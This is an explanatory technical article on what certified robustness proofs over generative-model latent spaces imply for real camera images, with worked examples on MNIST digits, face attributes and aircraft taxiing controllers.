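# What latent-space robustness certificates mean when the generator is imperfect

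## Generators, latent spaces and robustness certificates

A latent-space robustness certificate is a mathematical proof about how a neural network behaves on images produced by a second network, a generative model. It covers every image, or a stated share of the images, that the generative model makes from some region of its inputs. Engineers want these proofs for image classifiers and for controllers that steer by camera, because ordinary testing tries only a finite number of images. But the generative model only approximates real camera images, so the proof's practical value depends on how good the approximation is, and in which respects.

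### Adversarial examples and certified radii

The example here is a classifier of handwritten digits. Its input is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. It returns one score for each of the ten digits, and the digit with the highest score is its answer. Networks trained on MNIST, the standard collection of such pictures, classify nearly all of its test pictures correctly. But an attacker who can compute how the scores change with each pixel can often add a faint pattern to a picture of a 7 that makes the network classify it as a 3, though any person would still read it as a 7. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the network's answer becomes wrong while the true label stays the same.

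Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* that some defences, such as training on adversarial examples, make attacks harder without guaranteeing anything, and that attackers who adapt to them often succeed. Certified defences come with a proof, usually that the network's decision does not change within a certain distance of an image in pixel space, called the certified radius. Distance may mean the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm). The images within the radius form a ball around the original.

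The size of the radius depends on how far ahead the winning class is and how quickly that lead can shrink. Emmanouilidis and colleagues derive it in closed form for a classifier that scores each class by a kind of distance from the class's centre. If m(x) is the gap between the two highest scores at input x, then in the simpler case of their theorem the radius is m(x)/(2c), where 2c bounds the rate at which the gap can close as the input moves away from x. They also define the quantity that a certified defence should keep small, the robust risk:

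R(ε) = Pr over (x, y) [ there is an x′ within distance ε of x with f(x′) ≠ y ].

The probability runs over real images x with their labels y, and the ball sits around each of them. (The latent space in their title belongs to an encoder, a network that turns images into vectors. Their certificate concerns inputs near a given image, and no generator comes into it.)

For most networks no such formula exists, so certification uses a verifier, a program that bounds a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs at once. Suppose each pixel of the 7 may vary by 0.1 either way. The verifier computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron could take. For example, if a neuron doubles an input between 0.4 and 0.6 and subtracts another between 0.1 and 0.3, its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for "7" at the last layer is above the highest possible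 score for every other digit, the classifier answers 7 on all the infinitely many pictures in the set. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, so a failed proof does not show that an error exists. To show that, the verifier must find a counterexample, an actual input that the network gets wrong.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) indicates what verifiers can prove for pixel balls. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, one network classifies 83.54% of test images correctly, and a leading verifier proves 66.04% correct at a radius of 2/255, or two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. For a network of the same design trained for a radius of 8/255, the corresponding figures are 57.19% and 35.49%. Both radii are tiny, and guaranteeing robustness at the larger one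 already lowers accuracy considerably.

### What a generator does

A generator G is a network that maps a latent vector z, a list of numbers, to an image G(z). The latent space is the space of these vectors, and it usually has far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. A generator trained on MNIST turns nearly every latent vector into something like a digit, and a small step in latent space tends to change the digit smoothly, making it a little thicker or more slanted. The range of G is the set of all images it can produce.

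Generators fall into four main families. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell training images from generated ones, while training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer do so. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a narrow distribution of latent vectors, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image and serves as the generator. A normalizing flow builds an image through a chain of exactly invertible steps. A diffusion model starts from random noise of the same size as the image and removes the noise over many steps. Two differences between these families matter for a certificate.

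| Generator | From a real image back to a latent vector | Range within pixel space |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | No built-in route; one must search for the z whose image comes closest, and the match is usually inexact | Thin: no more dimensions than the latent space |
| VAE | The encoder supplies a z in one pass; decoding it gives a similar image, rarely an identical one | Thin, if one takes the decoder's output without added noise |
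| Normalizing flow | Exact, by running the steps backwards | In principle, all of it |
| Diffusion model | Approximate, by running a deterministic version of the sampler in reverse; no single starting vector suffices if each step adds fresh noise | In principle, all of it; thin if the model works in an autoencoder's compressed space |

The generator's range is "thin" in the sense that it has fewer dimensions than the space around it and fills none of that space's volume, like a sheet of paper in a room. A generator with eight latent coordinates produces a set of at most eight dimensions inside the 784-dimensional space of digit pictures. If a little independent random noise is added to every pixel of a picture, the probability that the result lies exactly on the generator's range is zero. A flow avoids this problem because every image has its own latent vector, but that vector may lie outside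 the region covered by any proof. To represent every image exactly, a flow also needs a latent space as large as the image, which removes much of what makes a latent space attractive for verification.

### Why verify through a generator

Balls in pixel space are suited to invisible noise and little else. Slanting a handwritten 7 by a few degrees turns some pixels along the edge of the stroke from black to white, a change of nearly 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ ball around the original 7 therefore needs a radius above 0.5 to contain the slanted one. Every ball of that size, whether centred on a 7 or a 3, also contains the uniformly grey image in which all pixels equal 0.5. No classifier can label that image both 7 and 3, so no classifier can have a certified radius that large on both digits, even if it classifies slanted digits perfectly.

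The same difficulty arises with photographs. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face turning 5° from the camera, which can change the pixels far more than existing pixel-based guarantees allow at reasonable accuracy. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a wing-mounted camera, and notes that pixel noise misses variations such as lighting conditions and skid marks on the runway. Specifying the plausible inputs directly would have required defining, in terms of pixels, all the images that look like a runway. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) observe in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that there is no established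 mathematical model of the images a system may encounter in the world. A generator trained on examples is a substitute for such a model.

With a generator, the specification becomes short. One picks a region Z of latent space, for instance the vectors that correspond to slants of up to ten degrees, and seeks to prove that

f(G(z)) = 7 for every z in Z,

where f is the classifier. Since the output of G has the same format as the input of f, the two networks joined end to end form a single network that takes a latent vector and returns ten scores. A verifier can treat it like any other. If the proof succeeds, Z is the certified region.

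For the aircraft, Katz and colleagues joined a generator to the steering network. The images have 128 pixels after downsampling, but the joined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables for other variation in the view. They could then divide the range of positions and headings into cells, bound the steering commands possible in each, and prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway and approach its centre. If the same method were applied to the raw images, the number of cells needed would grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

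Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, posed the problem in a form close to the digit example. A generator produces altered versions of one labelled picture, and the verifier must prove that the classifier labels every version correctly. One of their digit problems has become a standard benchmark. Its generator applies a shear (a sideways slant), and the region to be certified is a ball in latent space around the average shear for that picture. Ladner and colleagues report that six tools in the 2026 competition settled all 72 instances, proving 64 and refuting 8. In each refuted instance, some latent vector in the ball yields an image that the classifier mislabels.

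Despite these successes, a low-dimensional region can still be hard to verify. A generator maps even a straight line of latent vectors to a curved path in pixel space, and methods that enclose the path in a convex set (one containing the straight line between any two of its points) also include many points that are not on it. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) give the example of a head that turns from left to right. Any convex set that contains both end views also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a double face that the generator never produces. When they trained a VAE on MNIST and analysed the lines between pairs of encoded digits, two established convex methods could prove nothing. Their own verifier, which follows the path in short segments and encloses only some of them in boxes, gave useful bounds. Bharadhwaj and colleagues avoid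 the problem by training the classifier to share the generative model's encoder and latent space, so the verifier can start from the latent vector and never needs to bound an image.

### Real images, generated images and the data manifold

The real distribution P is the distribution of images the network receives in use, such as digits scanned in a sorting office. The generated distribution Q is the distribution of the generator's outputs G(z), where z is drawn at random from the latent distribution. GAN training is meant to bring Q close to P, but it has only a finite set of training images to represent P, and it can leave whole kinds of image out of Q, a failure called mode collapse.

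The hope that a low-dimensional G could match P rests on the manifold hypothesis, according to which the real images of a domain lie on or near a curved surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Choosing 784 brightness values at random produces static and almost never a digit. Real 7s differ from one another in a limited number of ways, such as slant, thickness, size, position and whether the stem has a bar. The data manifold is an idealisation, since sensor noise moves every photograph slightly off any such surface, and images of different kinds may lie on separate pieces of different dimension. The range of a GAN or VAE is a learned surface that should run close to the data manifold, but training does not guarantee that the two coincide anywhere.

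A verifier does not check whether the generator is accurate. Mirman and colleagues observe that one can test a classifier with a trusted generator, test a generator with a trusted classifier, or, trusting neither, test only whether the two agree. The calculation is the same in all three cases, so one needs separate grounds for trusting the generator before reading the result as a fact about the classifier's behaviour in the world.

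A pixel-ball certificate covers a particular real image and its neighbours, so the proved set contains at least one real image. A latent-space certificate covers the images generated from a set of latent vectors, which may include no real image. Katz and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the images their generator can produce, and they consider it unlikely that the generator would exactly reproduce even its own training images. Suppose a verifier has proved f(G(z)) = 7 for every z in Z, and a camera photographs a slanted 7 that G does not produce for any z. Does the proof imply anything about the classifier's answer on that photograph?

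## What a certificate over generated images states

By itself, the proof implies nothing about the photograph. A classifier can satisfy the proved statement and still classify the photograph as a 3, because no step of the proof evaluates the classifier on that image. Some certificates are even weaker because they apply only to a share of the generated images, or to an average over them.

### Four forms of certificate

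Let c be the intended class and p the latent distribution. Usually p is a standard normal, in which each coordinate of z independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Published certificates take four main forms.

| Form | Statement | What remains open about a real image |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | For all z in Z: f(G(z)) = c | Whether it equals, or lies near, any G(z) with z in Z |
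| Share | Pr over z ~ p [ f(G(z)) = c ] ≥ 1 − δ | The same, and whether images like it belong to the failing share |
| Neighbourhood | Pr over z ~ p [ for all z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε: f(G(z′)) = c ] ≥ 1 − δ | The same, and whether its real variations correspond to latent moves shorter than ε |
| Mean radius | Mean over z ~ p of r(G(z)) ≥ ρ | Whether it lies within the radius of any particular generated image |

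In the last row, r(x) is the certified radius around x in pixel space, or 0 if the classifier gets x wrong.

A universal certificate implies a share certificate, because a proof over Z covers at least the fraction of latent draws that fall in Z. But "every z in Z" may describe a small part of what the generator makes, because that fraction shrinks quickly as the number of coordinates grows. If Z lets every coordinate vary between −1 and 1, it contains 47% of draws with two coordinates and about 5% with eight. To contain 99% of draws with eight coordinates, Z must extend to about ±3.2 on each, and larger regions are harder to verify.

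A share certificate can hold even when the classifier fails on every image of one kind. Suppose that 1% of the generator's 7s have a bar through the stem, and that the classifier gets all of those wrong and all the others right. The certificate holds with δ = 0.01. In a country where most people bar their 7s, the same classifier would fail on most real 7s.

A neighbourhood certificate rules out errors within a latent distance ε of most of the draws, but steps of the same latent length can change the image differently. A step of length 0.1 may thicken a digit's stroke slightly in one latent direction and tilt the whole digit in another.

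A mean-radius certificate covers some images outside the generator's range, since a pixel-space ball around G(z) contains many images that G cannot produce. But the mean does not show which balls are large. For example, a mean radius of 0.5 could come from a radius of 1 on half of the generated images and 0 on the rest.

### Estimating a share by sampling

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, define a share certificate, which they call global correctness, and a neighbourhood certificate, which they call global robustness. They use a separate generator for each digit, so every generated image has an intended label. A classifier is δ-correct if, for each digit c, it assigns the label c to at least a share 1 − δ of the images from that digit's generator. They explicitly assume that the generators produce a wide variety of images, almost all of them realistic. For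 global robustness, they also assume that small moves in latent space produce small variations of a realistic image.

They estimate the share by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing many latent vectors at random and counting how often the classifier returns the intended digit. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n draws, and they put the precision at 0.01, or one percentage point, for 10,000 draws. When the true share is near 99%, the standard error is smaller, about 0.1 percentage points. Sampling can still miss a small set of failing latent vectors.

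They tested eight classifiers against two kinds of GAN. One learned from the standard MNIST training set, and the other from a set four times as large, enlarged with rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Six of the classifiers show the pattern (all figures are percentages correct):

| Classifier | Simple GAN | Augmented GAN | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training | 98.89 | 92.82 | 99.79 |
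| Large, standard training | 99.38 | 93.80 | 99.80 |
| Small, augmented training | 97.84 | 95.2 | 99.90 |
| Large, augmented training | 99.25 | 97.66 | 99.84 |
| Trained on adversarial examples | 98.87 | 93.17 | 99.6 |
| Trained by defensive distillation | 99.64 | 94.78 | 99.17 |

These networks score almost the same on the test set, but their scores span almost five points on the augmented GAN. Their ranking also depends on the generator. The distilled network comes last on the test set and first on the simple GAN. For the small network, augmented training lowers the score on one GAN and raises it on the other. Each percentage therefore measures how a classifier performs on one generator's images, not its accuracy on handwriting in general.

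To test realism, Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people. They counted 96 as correctly identified and the other four as rubbish or misread, though their breakdown of the identified digits (63, 26 and 8) adds up to 97. They concluded that a classifier should reach at least 89% against this generator, or 96% to match human perception. All eight classifiers scored above 97% on the simple GAN. If the five people judged images from that generator, the classifiers probably returned the intended digit for some images that people could not read or read differently, and each of those answers counted as a success. With a sample of only 100, the true share of legible digits could be anywhere from about 90% to 99%.

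They defined global robustness but did not verify it. One robustness check on a medium-sized network took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, and a decent estimate needs tens of thousands of checks. At a minute each, 10,000 checks take about a week. Instead, they searched for counterexamples, which are pairs of latent vectors within ε of each other whose images the classifier labels differently. One search tried ten random directions at each of 16 steps, and another followed the gradient of the wrong digit's score. Both found such pairs in under a minute.

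To test how much the results depend on the choice of generator, they also split EMNIST, a larger dataset with about 34,000 images of each digit, into two disjoint halves and trained a GAN on each by the same procedure. The two GANs gave similar results against every classifier. They infer that global correctness does not depend dramatically on the generator, provided that it is reasonably good and well trained.

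The experiment shows only that the scores hardly depend on which half of EMNIST the generator learned from. Both GANs had the same design and training procedure, and their data came from the same collection, so they could easily miss the same kinds of image. Suppose that 2% of real 7s have a bar and that this kind of GAN drops rare shapes. A classifier that is right on 99% of plain 7s and on no barred ones will score 99% against both GANs and 97% on real 7s. In the table above, changing the GAN's training data moved the smallest classifier's score by six points, which also counts against the broader conclusion. Comparing generators from different families, or generators trained on separately collected data, would be a more demanding test.

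### Proved bounds along a latent path

Sampling is unnecessary when the latent region is simple enough. Mirman and colleagues certify what a second network detects in the faces decoded from a straight segment between two latent vectors, such as the encodings of a portrait and its mirror image. Their deterministic guarantee is that the detector gives the same answer on every image decoded from the segment, while their probabilistic guarantee provides proved lower and upper bounds on the share of the segment where it gives that answer.

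To compute the bounds, the verifier gives each piece of the path a weight equal to the probability that a random point on the latent segment falls in that piece. When a layer bends a piece, the verifier cuts it at the bend and divides the weight in proportion to length. When the verifier encloses several pieces in a box, it adds up their weights. At the output, it adds the weights of the pieces and boxes that lie wholly on the correct side of the decision boundary, and the total is a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer. In the paper's worked example, a box of weight 0.6 lies wholly on the correct side and a segment of weight 0.4 contains an error, so the answer is correct on at least 60% of the path. Cutting the segment where it crosses the boundary would tighten the bound.

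The average gap between the upper and lower bounds was below 0.002 across 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, and the computation took under 30 seconds. These bounds hold with certainty, whereas the sampling method used for comparison offered 99.99% confidence and often ran out of time.

One of their certificates covers a path along a latent direction that adds a moustache to a face. It proves that 30 of the detector's 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stay constant along the whole path, and that the answer for "no beard" is correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of it. A reader who trusts the generator will conclude that the detector mistook the moustache for a beard on the other 16.5%, while one who trusts the detector will conclude that the generator drew a beard as well. Deciding between these explanations requires looking at the images, because the bounds, though tight, don't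 distinguish a detector error from a generator error.

The path also begins and ends at the decoder's reconstructions of the real photographs, rather than at the photographs themselves. Mirman and colleagues' general definition uses the detector's output on the first reconstruction as the reference answer. They therefore bound the detector's consistency along the path, and a detector can be consistent while being wrong throughout.

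### The mean certified radius and GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, use the mean-radius form. Let Δ(x) be the Euclidean length of the smallest pixel change that alters the classifier's answer on x, or 0 if the answer is already wrong. They would like to know the mean of Δ over the real distribution P. Since P is unknown, they average over generated images instead. For a generated image of class c they compute

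g(G(z)) = √(π/2) · max{ f_c(G(z)) − max over k ≠ c of f_k(G(z)), 0 },

where f_k is the classifier's confidence in class k, between 0 and 1. Their theorem states that the mean of g is a certified lower bound on the classifier's true global robustness "with respect to G", which means the mean of Δ over generated images. The score needs one pass through the classifier per image and no access to its weights, so they could also apply it to six online face-analysis services.

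The published proof does not establish this theorem for an arbitrary classifier. The factor √(π/2) comes from a lemma about averages over Gaussian noise. If a function takes values between 0 and 1, its average over standard normal noise changes by at most √(2/π) per unit shift in the centre of the noise. Here the noise is the latent vector z, so the lemma limits the effect of moving z. The proof applies this limit to a change δ in the pixels, G(z) + δ, which the lemma does not justify.

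As a counterexample, suppose that generated digits always have a black top-left pixel. Suppose also that a classifier returns the right digit with full confidence when that pixel is black, and a wrong digit when its brightness exceeds 0.01. Every generated image then scores √(π/2), about 1.25, even though changing that one pixel by just over 0.01 makes the classifier return a wrong digit.

The paper's "calibrated" scores show the same difficulty. Calibration rescales the confidences without changing the predicted class, so Δ stays the same, yet one model's score rises from 0.124 to 1.116. Li and colleagues found that the average score was below the perturbation a standard attack needed for all 17 models they tested on CIFAR-10, but a successful attack gives only an upper limit on Δ, so the score may still exceed Δ. The mean-radius form remains meaningful if each image's radius comes from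 a sound method, such as a verifier.

A second theorem guarantees that the sample mean lies within ε of the true mean, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples n is at least 32e·log(2/δ)/ε². An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence therefore requires about 128,000 generated images. The experiments used 500, for which the formula allows an error of up to 0.80, more than any uncalibrated score on CIFAR-10. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tool for averages of bounded quantities, gives a more useful bound of 0.08 for the same 500 images. Both bounds apply only to the difference between the mean over a sample of generated images and the mean over all generated images.

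Even if the radii were sound, a score "with respect to G" could differ from one on real images. Li and colleagues ran the same attack on generated images and compared the results with those on the CIFAR-10 test set. All 17 models resisted it more often on generated images, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Li and colleagues' own score was lower on 500 real test images than on generated ones for 15 models and equal for the other two. An auditor who used only this generator would have overestimated these classifiers' robustness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends crucially on how well the generator approximates the real distribution.

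### Image changes defined through a generator

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) presents its framework, GCERT, as the first to offer sound and complete certification for changes such as rotation, rain or closed eyes. Certification is sound if it never certifies a network that fails on any changed image, and complete if it never rejects a network that is right on all of them.

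GCERT represents each kind of change as a direction s in latent space. If z is the latent vector of the original image, the changed versions are

x′ = G(z + t·s), with t between 0 and some maximum.

These latent vectors form a straight segment, which existing verifiers can handle. Yuan and colleagues impose two requirements on the generator. Independence means that moving along s alters only the intended property, so that closing the eyes does not change the hair. They obtain suitable directions by factoring the matrix of the generator's derivatives. Continuity means that the image changes neither too fast nor too slowly as z moves:

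d(z, z′)/C ≤ D(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C·d(z, z′).

Here d is distance in latent space, C is a constant, and D measures how much the meaning of the image differs. Yuan and colleagues call D an implicit metric and give no formula for it.

Their lemma states that the certification is sound if and only if the verifier is sound and the segment contains every changed image. They argue that continuity guarantees the second condition, because a missing changed image would require two different latent vectors to produce the same image, which the inequality rules out.

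This argument works only if the missing image is itself an output of G. Under their definition it always is, since a changed image is G(z + t·s), and the segment contains all such images. But if "a rotated 7" means a photograph of a 7 on a sheet of paper that someone has turned in front of a camera, that photograph may lie outside the range of G, where the inequality does not apply. A generator that draws every stroke a little too thick could satisfy the inequality and produce none of the real rotated images. With a GAN, even the starting image usually only approximates the real one.

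Continuity depends on training. An additional loss term pulls the image at an intermediate latent vector towards a blend of the two end images, weighted by that vector's position between the two ends. Training only reduces this term, and only at randomly chosen latent vectors, so it does not guarantee continuity, although Yuan and colleagues argue that it does. If the term reached zero, the generator would produce a cross-fade between the end images rather than a rotation, but its ordinary training loss counteracts that tendency.

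They also tested continuity directly. They generated pairs of images that differed by a known rotation, shift, scaling or shear, sampled latent vectors between them, and measured each resulting image by the smallest rectangle that encloses the digit. In all 10,000 checks, no sampled image differed from the end images by more than the allowed amount. This is evidence that the segment contains few images that do not belong there. The checks do not test whether the segment contains every real rotated image, which soundness requires.

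A comparison with DeepG, an earlier tool, has the same limitation. DeepG encloses all the true rotations of an image in bounds on each pixel, along with some images that are not rotations. For rotations of up to 30°, its bounds averaged 0.120 wide and GCERT's averaged 0.075. Yuan and colleagues credit the difference to GCERT's greater precision. Narrower bounds are an improvement only if they still contain every true rotation, and a generator that omitted some rotations would also produce narrower bounds.

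GCERT's results therefore hold for rotation as the generator renders it. Yuan and colleagues report that their smallest digit classifier tolerates rotations of 41.1° on average, but the verifier's proof is about a latent segment, and converting that segment to degrees relies on the generator's accuracy. They also state that GCERT cannot certify a change missing from the generator's training data, such as opening the eyes when every training face had them closed, and they advise users to add such images to the data.

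### When the generator is the deployed system

This difficulty disappears when the goal is to certify the generated outputs themselves. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) studies generators that produce plans, such as a vehicle's path over the next several seconds. The requirement is a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions over time such as "reach the goal within ten seconds and never enter the obstacle". The method searches the latent space for boxes in which a verifier can prove that every generated plan satisfies the formula. It then restricts the generator to latent vectors from those boxes, without changing their relative probabilities. Plans from the modified generator satisfy the formula with probability 1.

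The proof covers exactly the plans that the system outputs, so it holds even when a plan is unrealistic. The generator learned to imitate the trajectories of a physical system, but the proof applies only to the planned trajectory. If the vehicle skids or responds late, its actual path may violate the formula.

### The size of generators in current proofs

The generators in these proofs are small compared with those that produce the most realistic pictures. Mirman and colleagues analysed a decoder with 74,128 neurons and a detector with 24,676, for images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the region they analysed was a single line. Yuan and colleagues used a complete verifier for digits of 32 by 32 pixels and a faster, incomplete one for driving scenes of 256 by 128 pixels. They reported in 2023 that certification tools could not handle face images of 256 by 256 pixels.

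Generators have also become regular test problems for verifiers. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list a benchmark named cgan, the usual abbreviation for a conditional GAN, which produces images with a requested property. The tools entered on this benchmark included Marabou, nnenum and α,β-CROWN, three of the eight in the competition. Success on such benchmarks, including the digit-shearing problems of 2026, shows only that a verifier can analyse the joined network.

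A certificate needs a generator that can be verified and that approximates real images well. Shrinking the generator makes verification easier but often makes the approximation worse.

### Five premises for a claim about real inputs

We need five premises to conclude from a universal certificate that the classifier correctly labels the photographed 7, which we call x.

1. **The proof is correct.** The verifier must be free of errors, and it must have analysed the same networks that are in use. Brix and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team helped to uncover an error in the competition version of Marabou: on one kind of network, an optimiser it relied on could report that no counterexample existed where the organisers expected one. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one.
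2. **Real inputs are near the certified images.** For x there must be some z in the certified region Z for which the reconstruction distance between x and G(z) is small. A small distance to an image from elsewhere in latent space does not help.
3. **The remaining distance does not change the decision.** The classifier must give the same answer on x as on G(z), for instance because the certified radius around G(z) exceeds the distance between them.
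4. **The true label is constant over the region.** Every image from Z, and every real image matched to one, must really be a 7. Otherwise the verifier has proved that the classifier gives a constant answer where the right answer varies.
5. **Deployment resembles the data used to check all this.** Engineers can measure distances and inspect labels only on images they have already collected. A new scanner or a different population of writers can invalidate those measurements while leaving the proof intact.

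The first three premises imply that f(x) = 7, and the fourth makes that answer correct. The fifth extends the conclusion from the images that engineers have examined to the ones the classifier will receive. With a share certificate, the failures allowed by δ are an additional source of error. Because δ is a fraction of generated images, one cannot simply add it to error rates measured on real images.

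## Real images that lie near the generator's range but not in it

A certificate can imply the classifier's answer on a photograph that the generator never produces exactly, provided the generator produces an image close enough to it. Exact matches almost never happen, and for the kind of generator that verifiers handle best, this follows from the number of latent coordinates alone.

### Why the range has zero volume

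Suppose that G maps d latent coordinates to an image of n pixels, with d smaller than n, and that G is piecewise linear. G is piecewise linear if all its neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. The proof then takes three steps.

1. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a generator with N neurons has at most 2^N patterns of on and off.
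2. Among latent vectors that share a pattern i, the generator is a fixed linear map plus a constant, G(z) = A_i z + b_i. Their images lie in a flat set of at most d dimensions. Since d < n, that set has no n-dimensional volume, just as a line has no area.
3. The range is contained in a union of finitely many such flat sets, so its volume is also zero.

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove the same for networks with smooth, strictly increasing activations such as the sigmoid. Continuity alone does not guarantee this result, since a Peano curve maps a line segment continuously onto a whole square. The latent space often has far fewer dimensions than the output space. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) gives the example of a generator with 512 latent coordinates and about 3 million output values.

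If sensor noise has a probability density over all n pixels, the real image x has probability 0 of lying in a generator range of zero volume, whatever a noiseless camera would have recorded. The bare certificate therefore almost never applies to x.

Stored images have only 256 brightness levels, so "probability 0" is an idealisation, but the actual probability is still nearly 0. Eight latent coordinates stored as 32-bit numbers can take at most 2^256 values, so G has at most 2^256 outputs. If noise is equally likely to leave each of a photograph's 784 pixels unchanged or move it by one brightness step, the photograph has 2^784 equally likely versions, and G can produce at most one in 2^528 of them.

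Removing the noise, so that real images lie exactly on a data manifold, would not help much. Arjovsky and Bottou show that two surfaces of less than full dimension normally meet, if at all, in a negligible part of each, as two curves on a page meet at isolated points. Exceptions require a special alignment, which an arbitrarily small random shift destroys. They deduce that some smooth discriminator separates almost all real images from almost all generated ones. They also trained a GAN for up to 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy approached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps, even when the generated samples looked good.

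A classifier could use such a discriminator to label generated images correctly and real ones wrongly. This classifier would satisfy a share certificate with δ = 0 and fail on almost every real image. But these theorems concern exact membership, and they hold however close the two surfaces are.

The argument does not apply to normalizing flows, but most images' latent vectors lie outside any practical certified region. With 784 latent coordinates, a region that lets each one vary between −1 and 1 contains about one in 10^130 draws from a standard normal. A region containing 99% of draws must extend to about ±4.4 on every coordinate. If the flow models all ten digits, that larger region includes pictures of every digit, so the claim that the classifier outputs 7 throughout it is false for any good classifier.

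*Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* points out that adding random noise to a GAN's output also extends its range to all of pixel space. But a proof for every possible noise value would again cover images of every kind, so the noise must be bounded to be useful in a universal certificate.

### The distance-and-radius argument

Let r(z) be the certified radius of f around the generated image G(z). If some z in Z satisfies

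‖x − G(z)‖ ≤ r(z),

then f(x) = f(G(z)). The latent-space certificate adds that f(G(z)) = 7, and hence f(x) = 7. Both distances must use the same norm, and z must belong to Z.

Suppose the radius around G(z) is 1.2 and the photographed 7 lies 0.7 away. The classifier then answers 7 on the photograph and, by the triangle inequality, on every image within 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 of it. If the photograph lies 1.5 away, the classifier may well answer 7, but neither proof rules out a different answer.

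For a single photograph that engineers already have, this is a roundabout method, since they could run f on it or certify a ball around it directly. The argument is more useful for images that nobody has taken yet. If every generated image from Z has a certified radius of at least ρ, then f answers 7 on every future image within ρ of any of them. (The same comparison can also serve as a run-time check on each new image.)

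The distance from the image to the generator's range must be small by the standards of current generators. Katz and colleagues note that changing a single pixel from white to black produces a Euclidean distance of 1, although generator errors usually spread over the whole picture. For CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues list three earlier certified methods that achieve a radius of 1.0 on only 34% to 39% of test images, and report higher figures for their own. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so an error of length 1.0 spread evenly across them changes each value by less than five of the 255 brightness steps.

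Generators of camera images often have larger errors. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained decoders that turn a system's physical state into a 96 by 96 greyscale image. The decoders' mean squared error per pixel was 0.0008 for a swinging pendulum and 0.0080 for a braking car, which correspond to typical Euclidean distances of about 2.7 and 8.6 between the real and generated images.

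The argument determines the classifier's decision on x, but not its true label. Suppose that a written 4 differs from a 9 only by a one-pixel gap at the top. Filling the gap changes the image by a distance of at most 1, so a certified radius of 1.2 around the 4 also contains the 9, and the classifier must mislabel the 9 as a 4.

### Lipschitz bounds for margins and control commands

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change with its input, and with it one can calculate a radius instead of running a verifier around each generated image. Let m(x) be the score for "7" minus the highest other score. If L is a Lipschitz constant for m, then

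m(x) ≥ m(G(z)) − L·‖x − G(z)‖.

The answer on x is 7 whenever the right-hand side is positive, that is, when the distance is less than m(G(z))/L. If each score changes by at most K per unit of distance, then L = 2K is large enough, because the winning score can fall by at most K per unit while another rises by at most K. So if a latent-space proof shows that m(G(z)) ≥ 2.4 for every z in Z, and L = 2, the answer is 7 on every image less than 1.2 from G(z) for some z in Z.

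A controller has a numerical output u(x) instead of a decision. Suppose that u changes by at most K per unit of distance, and that a verifier has proved that u(G(z)) lies between a and b for every z in Z. For a real image within ρ of one of these generated images,

a − Kρ ≤ u(x) ≤ b + Kρ.

If the proved steering range is −2° to 1°, K is 0.5° and ρ is 0.7, the range for real images is −2.35° to 1.35°. The range widens gradually as the distance grows, whereas a classifier's guarantee ends at the radius. A proof that an aircraft stays on the runway must use the wider range at every time step. The nearby generated image must also match the aircraft's actual position and heading, because the range proved for another position may cover different steering commands.

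The usual bound on K is the product of the bounds for each layer, which is often far too large. If each of ten layers can double a difference, the bound is 1,024, even if no real input comes near that rate. One remedy is to train networks with built-in Lipschitz constraints, as Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) do in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* to label every pixel of a street scene. They report competitive accuracy and certificates fast enough for real-time use.

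### Verifying a latent region and a pixel margin together

A verifier can also prove the result for all nearby images directly. The enlarged set consists of every image G(z) + e with z in Z and ‖e‖ ≤ ρ, and the property to prove is

f(G(z) + e) = 7 for every z in Z and every e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ.

The joined network now takes both z and e as inputs, adds e to G(z), and passes the sum to f. If the margin limits how much any pixel can change, each coordinate of e ranges from −ρ to ρ, and verifiers already accept inputs of this form. Unlike the range of G, the enlarged set has positive volume, so it can contain noisy photographs.

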